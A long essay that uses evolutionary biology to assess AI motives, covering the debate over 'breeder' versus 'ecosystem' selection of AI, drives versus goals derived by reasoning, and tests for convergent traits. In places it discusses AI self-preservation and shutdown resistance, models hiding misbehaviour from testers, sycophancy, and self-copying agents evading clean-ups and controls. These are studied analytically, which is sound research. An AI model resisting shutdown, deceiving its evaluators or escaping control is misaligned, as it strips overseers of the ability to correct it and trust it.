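Hendrycks had considered this distinction but set it aside, arguing that competitors don't choose freely, because they have to adopt whichever AI keeps them in business. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete hard too, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts penalise airlines that neglect safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

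The comparison suggests that competition strengthens whatever the market and the law reward, but does not determine what they reward. It is less reassuring about AI, because customers may never find out that an AI has misled them, whereas everyone can see a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft or reactors, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well.

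Breeding does not guarantee gentleness either. Animals usually count as domesticated if people control their reproduction, and people have bred some dogs to fight. If an army selected AI systems for how well they killed, those systems would be domesticated in the same sense. The analogy with dogs supports a prediction of docility only if the people selecting the systems want docility and can recognise it.

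### Darwinian spaces

Processes that meet Lewontin's conditions can still differ greatly. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares them in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely a process resembles a textbook case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich place AI on several of these dimensions, and its position on the others follows from how companies build and sell models.

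| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High but imperfect, with at most about one error per 10 billion DNA letters copied | Copies of a model are usually exact |
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate retraining and redesign |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small updates, but also wholesale replacement |
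| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Reproductive specialisation | High: offspring come from germ cells, not from the rest of the body | Partial: conversations don't change a model's weights, but developers may train later models on them |
| Fitness landscape | Fairly smooth, so similar variants do about equally well | Mixed: a slight lead over a rival may win a large contract |
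| Dependence of success on the individual's own traits | Strong | Partial, since price and distribution also matter |
| Direction of selection | None | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

AI is thus a marginal case on most dimensions, but some of the differences don't make it safer. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when improvements pass between lineages. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and this helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that a bacterium that takes a resistance gene from a quite different lineage doesn't have to wait for the right mutation.

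Boudry and Friederich consider the direction of selection the most important dimension. Breeders can't control which mutations occur, but they can still get docile dogs by choosing among the puppies that are born.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract distinguishes two regimes. In a **breeder regime**, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an **ecosystem regime**, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The paper argues that an ecosystem regime reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

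One of its examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his later PNAS commentary, notes that such worlds have produced parasites and even parasites of parasites. These arose without anyone directly selecting for parasitism, which is good evidence that uncontrolled copying can produce selfish behaviour in programs that have nothing like a human mind.

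The PNAS paper claims that some current methods are moving closer to an ecosystem regime. For example, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites a coding agent, and the system tests the new version before adding it to an archive of possible parents. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He seems right, but a breeder who chooses the tests in advance and lets a program do the selecting may never look at most of the offspring.

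Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt the comparison with animals. Farmers select cattle for milk and maize for size, traits that hardly affect whether humans can control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control other species because we have more of it. In terms of Lande's equation, cognitive ability and controllability may be negatively correlated, so that selecting for one reduces the other.

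Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and operates computers gains new ways to evade control as it improves, even if it gains no motive to use them. Chess programs are therefore good evidence that ability doesn't bring a desire for power, but weak evidence that capable agents will stay easy to control.

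The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and the PNAS paper compares this to ecology more than to husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers and dog breeders also selected independently, and that their differing tastes made any one outcome less likely. That argument applies to traits on which buyers disagree, such as how cautious an assistant should be, but nearly every buyer wants an agent that finishes the job cheaply, so habits that help with that could still spread widely.

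Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who try 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but customers who give it 10 million tasks should expect about 100 failures.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely accepts this but points out that breeders selected on outward traits for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. This breeding was not always safe, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. An AI system, unlike a potato, might also recognise that it is being tested.

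### Selecting for the appearance of docility

An AI that understands what its developers are selecting for could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would have reason to do this, but they reply that the argument risks being circular. It assumes an AI that is already selfish, when natural selection was supposed to explain the selfishness. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without provoking developers to select against it.

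This reply is convincing about AI systems that plan to deceive their developers. But selection can also favour hidden flaws that involve no plan. Suppose nine of 100 candidate models misbehave openly and one misbehaves only where testers don't look. Developers reject the nine. The hidden flaw is then the only one left, though it is barely more common than before, having risen from one model in 100 to one in 91.

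To spread further, the hidden flaw needs an advantage of its own. For example, a model that cuts corners might seem more productive, leading developers to base more of their next models on it. If that raised the odds that a model has the flaw by 5% each generation, the flaw would take about 92 generations to spread to half of all models. If it doubled the odds each time, seven generations would be enough. Developers replace models far less often than a training run updates a network, so small advantages have much less time to add up across generations of models than within a single training run, though large advantages could still matter quickly.

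Boudry argues that deceptive behaviour currently reduces a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. This is a reason to expect less of the deception that companies detect, but it gives little basis for predicting the deception they miss.

### Traits that no one chose

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, notes that domestication changes organisms through the unintended effects of human propagation as well as through deliberate selection. A market for AI could also change systems in ways their developers didn't intend. The PNAS paper argues that even if developers select for docility, online platforms may later select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters.

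Boudry replies that people would then be breeding AI for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This reply fits a company that wants addicted users, but it fits less well if a company keeps whichever assistant gets the most renewals and learns later that customers renewed because they could no longer manage without it. In a breeder regime, the people who decide which systems to copy may not know which traits they are selecting.

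Heylighen argued in August 2026, as Drexler does, that technologies spread because they are useful to people. Selection by users should therefore make AI the opposite of selfish, and tends to make it submissive or even sycophantic. Heylighen thinks such AI can still do harm. Chatbots that agreed too readily have encouraged people's delusions, and some of those people developed psychosis or killed themselves.

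Few developers or users would choose sycophancy, so Heylighen's argument gives an example of market selection going wrong without producing a desire for power. The argument is a good reason to doubt that buyers will favour an assistant that tries to dominate them, but a weaker reason to expect an assistant to treat anyone else well, because users select for submissiveness to themselves. A company might prefer a negotiating agent that defers to its managers and exploits its suppliers, just as some people want a dog that is gentle with its owner and vicious to strangers.

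Boudry goes further and says that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong, because customers' ratings and renewals affect which models a company keeps and how it trains the next ones. Flattery that customers mistake for good advice could therefore become more common. But this would favor flattery whether or not the model cared about its successors, so it gives no reason to expect the model to care about them.

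### When nobody controls the copying

Everyone in the PNAS exchange accepts that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of such competition would produce systems that seek dominance, try to preserve themselves and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he also agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence, because evolving systems could become dangerous well before they reached it.

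The PNAS paper calls for human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. The reason is that imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet and 1,000 of them are unusually good at hiding. A clean-up that destroys 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. A second clean-up leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 250 hidden ones. The program is nearly wiped out, but if the survivors start copying themselves again, most of the new population will be hard to find.

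Boudry accepts this too, but doubts it would lead to catastrophe. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry expects docile AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. The comparison is reasonable for programs that change slowly enough for defenders to study them. But the HUN-REN Centre warns that evolvable AI could pass on acquired improvements and redesign itself, without waiting for useful mutations.

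If copies of AI systems compete for a limited number of computers and nobody decides which ones stay, those that are better at persisting will become more common, whether they arose by accident or by design. Boudry and Friederich see redesign as a reason to doubt that blind selection would take over, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution, but planning mainly changes where new variants come from.

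How close current systems are to this is harder to say. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution. Copying alone isn't natural selection either, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI agent, together with the software around it, has five properties:

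- It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has some way of varying them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Rewards, market success or evasion of controls affect which versions last.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented servers.

A coding agent that keeps notes and rewrites its own instructions already has several of these properties. Whether it has the first may depend on an ordinary permission, such as being allowed to rent servers.

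An AI that escaped would begin with the traits its developers had given it. A commenter on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. *Getting Back to Nature* says that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, although many still thrive there. A newly feral AI might therefore be neither hostile nor very good at surviving. The longer its descendants competed without supervision, the less we could infer about them from the original's training.

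## Evolved drives and goals derived by reasoning

A person who stocks the pantry because a storm is coming has derived a goal by reasoning. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is also preparing for a shortage, but it is acting on a drive and doesn't have to foresee the shortage. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* describes this behaviour as innate in both red and grey squirrels, and The Irish Times' *The squirrel a bag of lice and fleas* reports that a surplus of food triggers it at any time of year.

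In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why evolution makes animals want useful things for their own sake. They imagine a squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and plans to do so partly by storing nuts. It might hide them better than real squirrels do, but it would need to understand winter, eating and mating, and how they are connected. Its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could do that, while a slight urge to hide nuts helped them immediately.

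They add that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of their nuts, apparently because they forget where they hid them. That seems to underrate squirrels, which may be good at recovering nuts even without knowing what storing them is for. Wildlife Online gives recovery rates from 26%, in a year with a heavy nut crop, to 95%. Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* describes an experiment in which squirrels dug up twice as many of their own nuts as of another squirrel's.

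People have drives of this kind too. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides 1992) calls organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, we should ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that mechanism suited the needs and supplies of our Pleistocene ancestors. It is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides 1990) traces this mistake to the assumption that because selection increases fitness, organisms are trying to increase it.

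### Why a drive can work better than the goal it serves

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show when selection would favour liking an action for its own sake. An animal has to decide whether to eat. Eating changes its chance of surviving to reproduce by Δ, but the animal has only an estimate, δ. If survival is worth 1 to the animal and the pleasure of eating is worth y, it eats when

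y + δ > 0

To maximize its fitness, the animal should eat whenever Δ > 0, meaning whenever eating would raise its chance of survival. If its estimates of Δ were always right, it would do best with y = 0, taking no pleasure in eating and eating only because it understood that eating helps. Pleasure is useful when the estimates are wrong. Suppose eating would raise the animal's chance of survival by three percentage points because a famine may be coming, but the animal has never seen a famine and thinks eating would lower its chance by two points. With y = 0 it doesn't eat, but with y = 0.04 it does, because the pleasure outweighs the estimated loss of 0.02. The same pleasure will also make it eat on days when the pessimistic estimate is correct, which lowers its chance of survival.

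Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that the pleasure should make up only for what the animal fails to understand. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate drive to court. Selection should also favour drives where a fact about the world is stable but hard to learn in one lifetime. Famine can return after generations of plenty, so we might expect a strong liking for food. The movements of prey change within a few years and hunters can observe them, so learning makes more sense there.

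### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested a similar idea on simulated agents that learned by reinforcement. They kept an agent's fitness, which stands for what evolution selects for or a designer wants, separate from the reward it learned from. They then tried thousands of reward functions to find the one that led to the highest fitness.

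One agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After each drink, there was a 10% chance per step that thirst would return. The best of the 3,240 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that did better than rewarding fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents with too strong an incentive to drink didn't eat often enough.

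In another experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening the boxes even when they were empty, and a psychologist might have called this early behaviour play. By the time food appeared, the agent already knew how to get it.

The most striking result comes from the 2010 sequel by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of a different one. The agent couldn't see worms from a distance, and its model of the world led it to expect food where it had found food before. These are the average numbers of worms that agents ate in 10,000 steps:

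| What the agent's reward was for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and mostly for doing what it hadn't done recently | 408.7 |

A designer who wanted an agent to eat worms would have done worse by rewarding only that than by giving no reward at all. Rewarding novelty worked because it kept the agent from returning to where the last worm had been.

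The extra rewards compensated for these agents' serious handicaps. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with enough time, a stable world and a good enough learning algorithm could do as well as possible with a simple reward for fitness. They also searched the possible rewards systematically, so the experiments show which drives would help an agent but not whether evolution would find them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) uses a more lifelike procedure, in which agents inherit reward functions from their parents and must find food to survive and reproduce.

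### When training would do the same

Developers usually write an AI's reward, so they can recreate these experiments by accident. Suppose a coding agent learns too slowly from a reward for finished programs, and its developers add a small reward for running tests. Singh and colleagues note that some extra rewards, called shaping rewards, speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and that their influence disappears as learning continues. Other extra rewards do change which behaviour is best, and an agent trained on one of them might keep running tests that no longer give it any useful information.

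A network might also develop a drive that nobody rewarded directly. This seems most likely when a step nearly always helps, the agent can't easily work out why, and training rarely includes cases where the step is useless. A language model understands much more about cause and effect than a squirrel does, so by Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning it should need fewer drives. But working out whether a step will help takes computation, and a habit of taking the step may score just as well as working it out each time if the habit is right 99% of the time.

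Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already happened with flattery. An AI that wanted to help people would praise them when praise was useful, but some chatbots have flattered users who were losing touch with reality. This looks to Yudkowsky and Soares like an impulse similar to the squirrel's. Flattery could also be a derived goal, if the model flatters people because it expects them to approve.

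In both cases the model has learned a **proxy goal**, a goal that went together with high scores in training and that the model pursues in place of what the developers wanted. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made proxies central to the debate with *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They were concerned with a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which they called a "mesa-optimizer", and they warned that its objective might differ from the one it was trained on. A proxy goal can have larger effects when its owner can plan. Humans built an industry to satisfy their taste for sugar, whereas a squirrel with a proxy goal just buries more nuts.

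In 2019 learned optimisers were largely hypothetical. Current models plan at length, but usually towards a goal set by a user, so their planning doesn't show that they have an objective of their own. Researchers now often discuss the problem as goal misgeneralisation. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) stresses that a model with this fault stays competent in new surroundings, unlike one that fails there. For example, the agent that ran to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese could still find its way through.

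Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's motives without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. In the update rule for reinforcement learning, the reward only sets how far the parameters move. An agent that gets a reward for picking up trash may come to want trash in the bin and never think about the reward. Assuming that the agent must want the reward resembles the mistake Tooby and Cosmides describe of treating evolution's "goal" as the organism's. But an agent can learn about its reward and start to want it, as the experiments with o3 suggest, so we need evidence about a particular model to tell whether it wants reward.

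### How a means can become an end

Animals can learn to value something that was at first only a means to a reward. If a sound regularly comes before food, the sound itself becomes rewarding. Singh and colleagues point out that this learned reward fades unless food keeps following the sound. Curiosity doesn't fade in the same way. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards, and hungry rats will sometimes explore instead of eating. Most psychologists therefore concluded that curiosity was an evolved drive.

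This difference is less clear in a deployed language model, because its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If the model learned in training to value something as a means, fixed weights keep that value from fading, so it may last as long as a built-in drive.

Suppose a coding agent often needs more computing time. At first, it reasons each time that its task is large and extra time would help, so it should ask for some. If the request nearly always comes before a reward, training strengthens the request along with the reasoning. A version that skips the reasoning and always asks will score just as well, or better if its developers penalise long answers. Eventually, the agent may ask for more time even when the task is tiny. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such goals "terminalized", and thinks an intrinsic drive towards power or survival is one possible explanation for some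 current models' misbehaviour.

A model could learn survival as a terminal goal directly from human text, without first reasoning that it must survive to achieve its other goals. Most characters in fiction want to live, whether or not they have anything to finish.

### Telling a drive from a derived goal

A goal derived by reasoning should disappear when pursuing it no longer helps, while an evolved drive should persist even then. Someone with diabetes who takes glucose tablets for low blood sugar has no use for them once the level is normal, but someone who likes sweets still likes them after reading about tooth decay. *Adaptation executors* makes the same point about taste buds. If taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

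The test also works in reverse, because a drive may not operate when it would help. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which beavers plugged holes at the sound of running water but ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. A beaver that wanted to keep its pond full would have plugged those too. Another test is to offer an easier way to reach the same end. A squirrel that hoarded in order to eat in January should lose interest in burying nuts if it understood that someone would reliably feed it all winter.

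That proviso matters for AI. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a company's database when it learns that it will be shut down tonight. In some trials its instructions say that the job will then be abandoned, and in others that another system will finish it. If the agent tries to prevent the shutdown in 40% of the trials where the job would be abandoned but only 4% of those where another system would finish it, its self-preservation came mostly from its goal of getting the job done. If the second figure is 35% instead, that goal explains very little of the agent's self-preservation.

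The 35% wouldn't prove that the agent had a survival drive. The agent might not believe the promise, or might expect the other system to do the job badly. To check, the researchers could let the agent watch the other system finish the work and only then announce the shutdown. If the agent still resisted, the database couldn't be the reason, but the agent might have some longer-term goal that required it to survive. A 4% result would be ambiguous too, since an agent with a survival drive might behave well because it suspected a test.

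Researchers often attribute the self-preservation seen so far in AI agents to derived goals. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments in which agents resisted deactivation and concludes that they did so in pursuit of a goal, not from a survival instinct. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measures self-preservation in agents that use tools, includes the same view in its definition. This view may well be right in most cases, but resistance alone can't establish it, because a drive would produce resistance too. Asking the agent isn't enough either, and *SurvAIval* treats an agent's stated reason as separate information because it can differ from what causes the action.

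Examining an agent's internal states might eventually settle such cases. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) used this approach to distinguish, with 100% accuracy, agents that valued their own continuation for its own sake from those that used it as a means. But these were simple agents in a grid world, and the researchers already knew the agents' goals. Such a method would be much harder to check on a language model whose goals are in dispute.

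### Whether alien drives would be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have many drives, most of them strange to us, because training strengthens whatever works, whether that is a wish to help people or a wish to please them. They think a superintelligence that grew out of such drives would pursue something pointless by human standards and cause human extinction as a side effect.

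In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith replied that alien motives can still be safe. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, also doubts that current models are as alien as the argument requires. They learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. When models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that their motives are stranger than they look.

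The main reply is that even if the motives are alien, they are not necessarily dangerous. For example, one AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two will disagree about some possible situations, just as two honest people may disagree about unusual cases. But the second AI is dangerous only if it actually encounters such a situation and schmonesty permits something catastrophic there.

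Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers can be reliable on new photographs even though pictures designed to fool them cause mistakes that no person would make. Producing the most catlike image possible is harder, because small errors in the concept of a cat matter much more. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about an AI that reshapes the world to fit its values, which is like producing the most catlike image. Carlsmith wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject harmful actions, which is more like sorting photographs.

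This answers the inference from "alien" to "catastrophic", but other dangers remain. Companies will want AI systems that pursue long-term results, and a system that refuses to lie might find a way to gain power without lying. Carlsmith accepts this, and points out that it would be a problem even if the system had a perfectly human concept of honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike its training, where schmonesty would have more chances to differ from honesty. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a large jump by training and testing each more capable system before it has a chance to do serious harm. That seems possible for systems somewhat beyond today's. Carlsmith agrees that relying on strange drives in a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

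For honesty, a drive may be safer than a derived goal. The late version of o3, for example, kept its promise reliably only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Steven Byrnes considers the same problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which proposes giving future AI systems some human drives, such as sympathy and a desire for approval, but not others, such as pleasure in an enemy's suffering. Byrnes worries that people may be honest partly because they can imagine getting caught. A sufficiently powerful AI could be sure of getting away with a lie, so it would have to stay honest even when honesty was no longer useful to it.

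## How to tell a convergent trait from a historical accident

Evolution is evidence about AI motives only where a trait evolved because it solves a problem that an AI also has. Some human traits are convergent in this sense. Others are contingent, meaning they depended on accidents and could easily have been absent, and we have no reason to expect AI training to repeat those accidents. Biologists have argued for decades about how many of the traits of living things belong in each group.

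### The tape of life

In the 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. His main example was the animals of the Burgess Shale, which lived about 500 million years ago. Few of them left descendants. One that may have is *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould thought survival had been more like a lottery among animals that were equally well adapted in different ways, so in a replay a different animal might survive and humans might never evolve. If the survivors had instead been better adapted, a replay would produce the same survivors.

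In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) found two claims in Gould's book. One is that evolution is unpredictable, so identical populations in identical environments can end up different. The other is that the outcome depends on the starting point. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, with no trace of where it started, but whales, though legless like fish, still have the remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

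Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks evolution is much more like the marble. He collects examples at every scale in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010). Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. Madagascar and tropical America each have their own poisonous frogs, which are strikingly alike. Bacteria and archaea, two very different kinds of microbe, independently evolved a motor that drives a tail-like filament.

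A list of successes can't tell us how often convergence fails to happen, so we should also look at apparent one-offs. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 55 innovations that had evolved repeatedly and 23 that biologists considered unique, including feathers, turtle shells and human language. Live Science reported that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij argues that the fossil record has lost many of the other cases. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that he expects even human language to reappear if evolution were replayed. But language is the exception among the 23 because it is recent, so gaps in the ancient record can't explain why we know of only one case.

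### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould lamented that nobody could perform the experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had started a small version of it a year earlier, in 1988. Lenski founded twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of the same broth. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which stay alive, so they can compare the bacteria with their descendants or let them evolve again.

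Blount (2017) reports in *Replaying Evolution* that after 66,500 generations, all twelve populations had larger cells that grew faster on glucose, their main food. Their fitness was very similar, and they had often acquired mutations in the same genes, though never the same complete set.

One of the twelve populations, called Ara-3, also evolved the ability to eat the citrate in its broth, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. A few cells became able to eat it around generation 31,000, and some 2,000 generations later their descendants had multiplied so much that the flask turned cloudy. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years no other population had evolved this ability.

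Ara-3 might have gained citrate use through a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or its earlier mutations might have made citrate use more likely to evolve. Blount and colleagues, who published their first results in 2008, revived bacteria from different points in Ara-3's history and let them evolve again. If the cause was luck alone, early bacteria should have evolved citrate use as often as late ones. In tests of more than 40 trillion cells, citrate use evolved again 17 times, always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no cases among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations.

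Further work revealed much of the history. Some cells in Ara-3 leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar, and others evolved to live on it. The chemical pathway that processes acetate also processes citrate. Then a rare mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which caused the cell to make a citrate transporter when oxygen was present. Without the last of the acetate mutations, taking in citrate would have made the cell sick. Once cells could benefit from citrate even slightly, selection reliably improved their ability to use it.

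Conway Morris accepts that the Ara-3 population's ability to use citrate was an accident but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. Both descriptions seem right, because we could safely have predicted that some microbes would use citrate, but not that Ara-3 would do so while the other eleven populations didn't. Similarly, it is easier to predict that some AI systems will hoard computing power than that a particular model will.

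### Repetition without independence

Counting how many times a trait evolved can be misleading if the lineages share the machinery that produced it. Among the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, for example, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have short-legged species that live on twigs and long-legged species that live on tree trunks and the ground. Twig lizards on different islands are rarely each other's closest relatives, so the same types must have evolved repeatedly. Beatty and the biologists who studied the lizards took this as evidence against Gould.

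Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, object that all these lizards started with nearly the same body and the same way of growing it. The islands show what selection does to an *Anolis* lizard, but it may do something very different to other organisms. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", because Gould's view predicts it. They give much more weight to cases in which different developmental mechanisms produced the same result.

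A few independent cases can therefore be better evidence than many related ones. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but every case depended on beetles, which are themselves an accident of Earth's history. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far fewer times, yet Powell and Mariscal would expect them on other planets because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

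Evidence of convergence can't require complete independence, since all animals share some genes. Vertebrates and insects both use a gene called *Pax-6* to start building their eyes. Powell and Mariscal still count complex eyes as strong evidence of convergence, because *Pax-6* doesn't cause the similarities in their structure. Shared machinery weakens the evidence only if it explains the resemblance. By this standard, two AI systems trained by gradient descent could still provide independent evidence about deception, provided that gradient descent doesn't itself make networks deceptive regardless of what they are trained to do.

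### Five tests

The debate suggests five tests for a trait that someone believes is convergent:

1. It has several independent origins, so no lineage inherited it or copied it from another.
2. It solves a problem that we can state without mentioning the trait.
3. It arises from varied starting points.
4. It is missing, or tends to disappear, where the problem is absent.
5. The problem has few other good solutions.

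Image-forming eyes do well on the first three and the last. They have arisen in vertebrates, molluscs, jellyfish and their relatives, and even some single-celled organisms. These eyes all use light to locate things, and the laws of optics allow only a few ways of doing that.

The larger cells that evolved in Lenski's flasks pass the first test but not the third. They arose twelve times, but always from the same ancestor in the same broth. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) conclude from many such studies that close relatives often evolve in the same way, while distant ones are more likely to diverge. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting AI motives, since a neural network is a more distant starting point from humans than any animal is.

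The second test guards against inventing a problem to fit the trait, which is especially easy with human psychology. The fourth checks whether the problem has anything to do with the trait. Many of Lenski's populations have lost the ability to grow on substances that the broth doesn't contain, which is what we would expect if that ability was useful only where those substances were available. If an AI agent stockpiled computing time even when its supply was unlimited, scarcity wouldn't explain the stockpiling.

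The fifth test matters because the same problem can have different solutions. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes both eat grubs that live in dead wood, but woodpeckers get them out with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, evolved a method that uses its fingers. Similarly, an AI that has to finish a long job despite interruptions could resist being switched off, or it could save its work often and leave good notes for its replacement, and we can't tell which it will do from the problem alone.

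Whether a trait counts as convergent also depends on how precisely we describe it. Powell and Mariscal point out that insulation is more likely to evolve again than blubber, because blubber is only one way of keeping warm. Similarly, "avoids being stopped before it finishes" is a safer prediction about an AI than "fears death", but it is less useful to developers because it covers both an agent that resists shutdown and one that leaves notes so its work can be continued.

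### Traits seen only in humans

Suppose that only humans care what others will say about them after they die. This trait has one known origin, so it fails the first test and we can't apply the third. We can infer from this single case that such a motive is possible, but we learn very little about how likely it is to arise in another intelligent species, let alone in an AI.

Finding a trait in the one intelligent species we examine is weak evidence that other intelligent species would have it. If we start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this one observation leaves a 95% chance that the true probability of an intelligent species having the trait is between about 16% and 99%. Even that overstates the evidence, because we chose the trait after noticing it in ourselves. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) warn of a similar bias in research on animal minds in *Transitions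 in cognitive evolution*, where they note that lists of the great steps in cognition favour whatever makes humans unique.

A trait found only in humans may not be an accident either, because the first species to evolve a trait may prevent others from doing so. Life has evolved two different ways of capturing energy from light, both early in its history. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that there are only two because the organisms using them filled the available niches and newcomers couldn't compete, not because the ability is hard to evolve. Humans may have had the same effect on other species that could have become more like us. If so, the lack of a second case is weak evidence about AI systems, since people build them deliberately and they don't have to find an empty niche.

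### How many cases is sixteen models?

Language models that share a trait are not independent origins of it, even if rival companies in several countries built them. The models learn from much of the same human text, and newer ones also learn from text that older ones wrote.

Running one model many times adds even less evidence. In Sober's terms, every run is another draw from the same urn. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating a model's repeated answers as if they came from independent participants.

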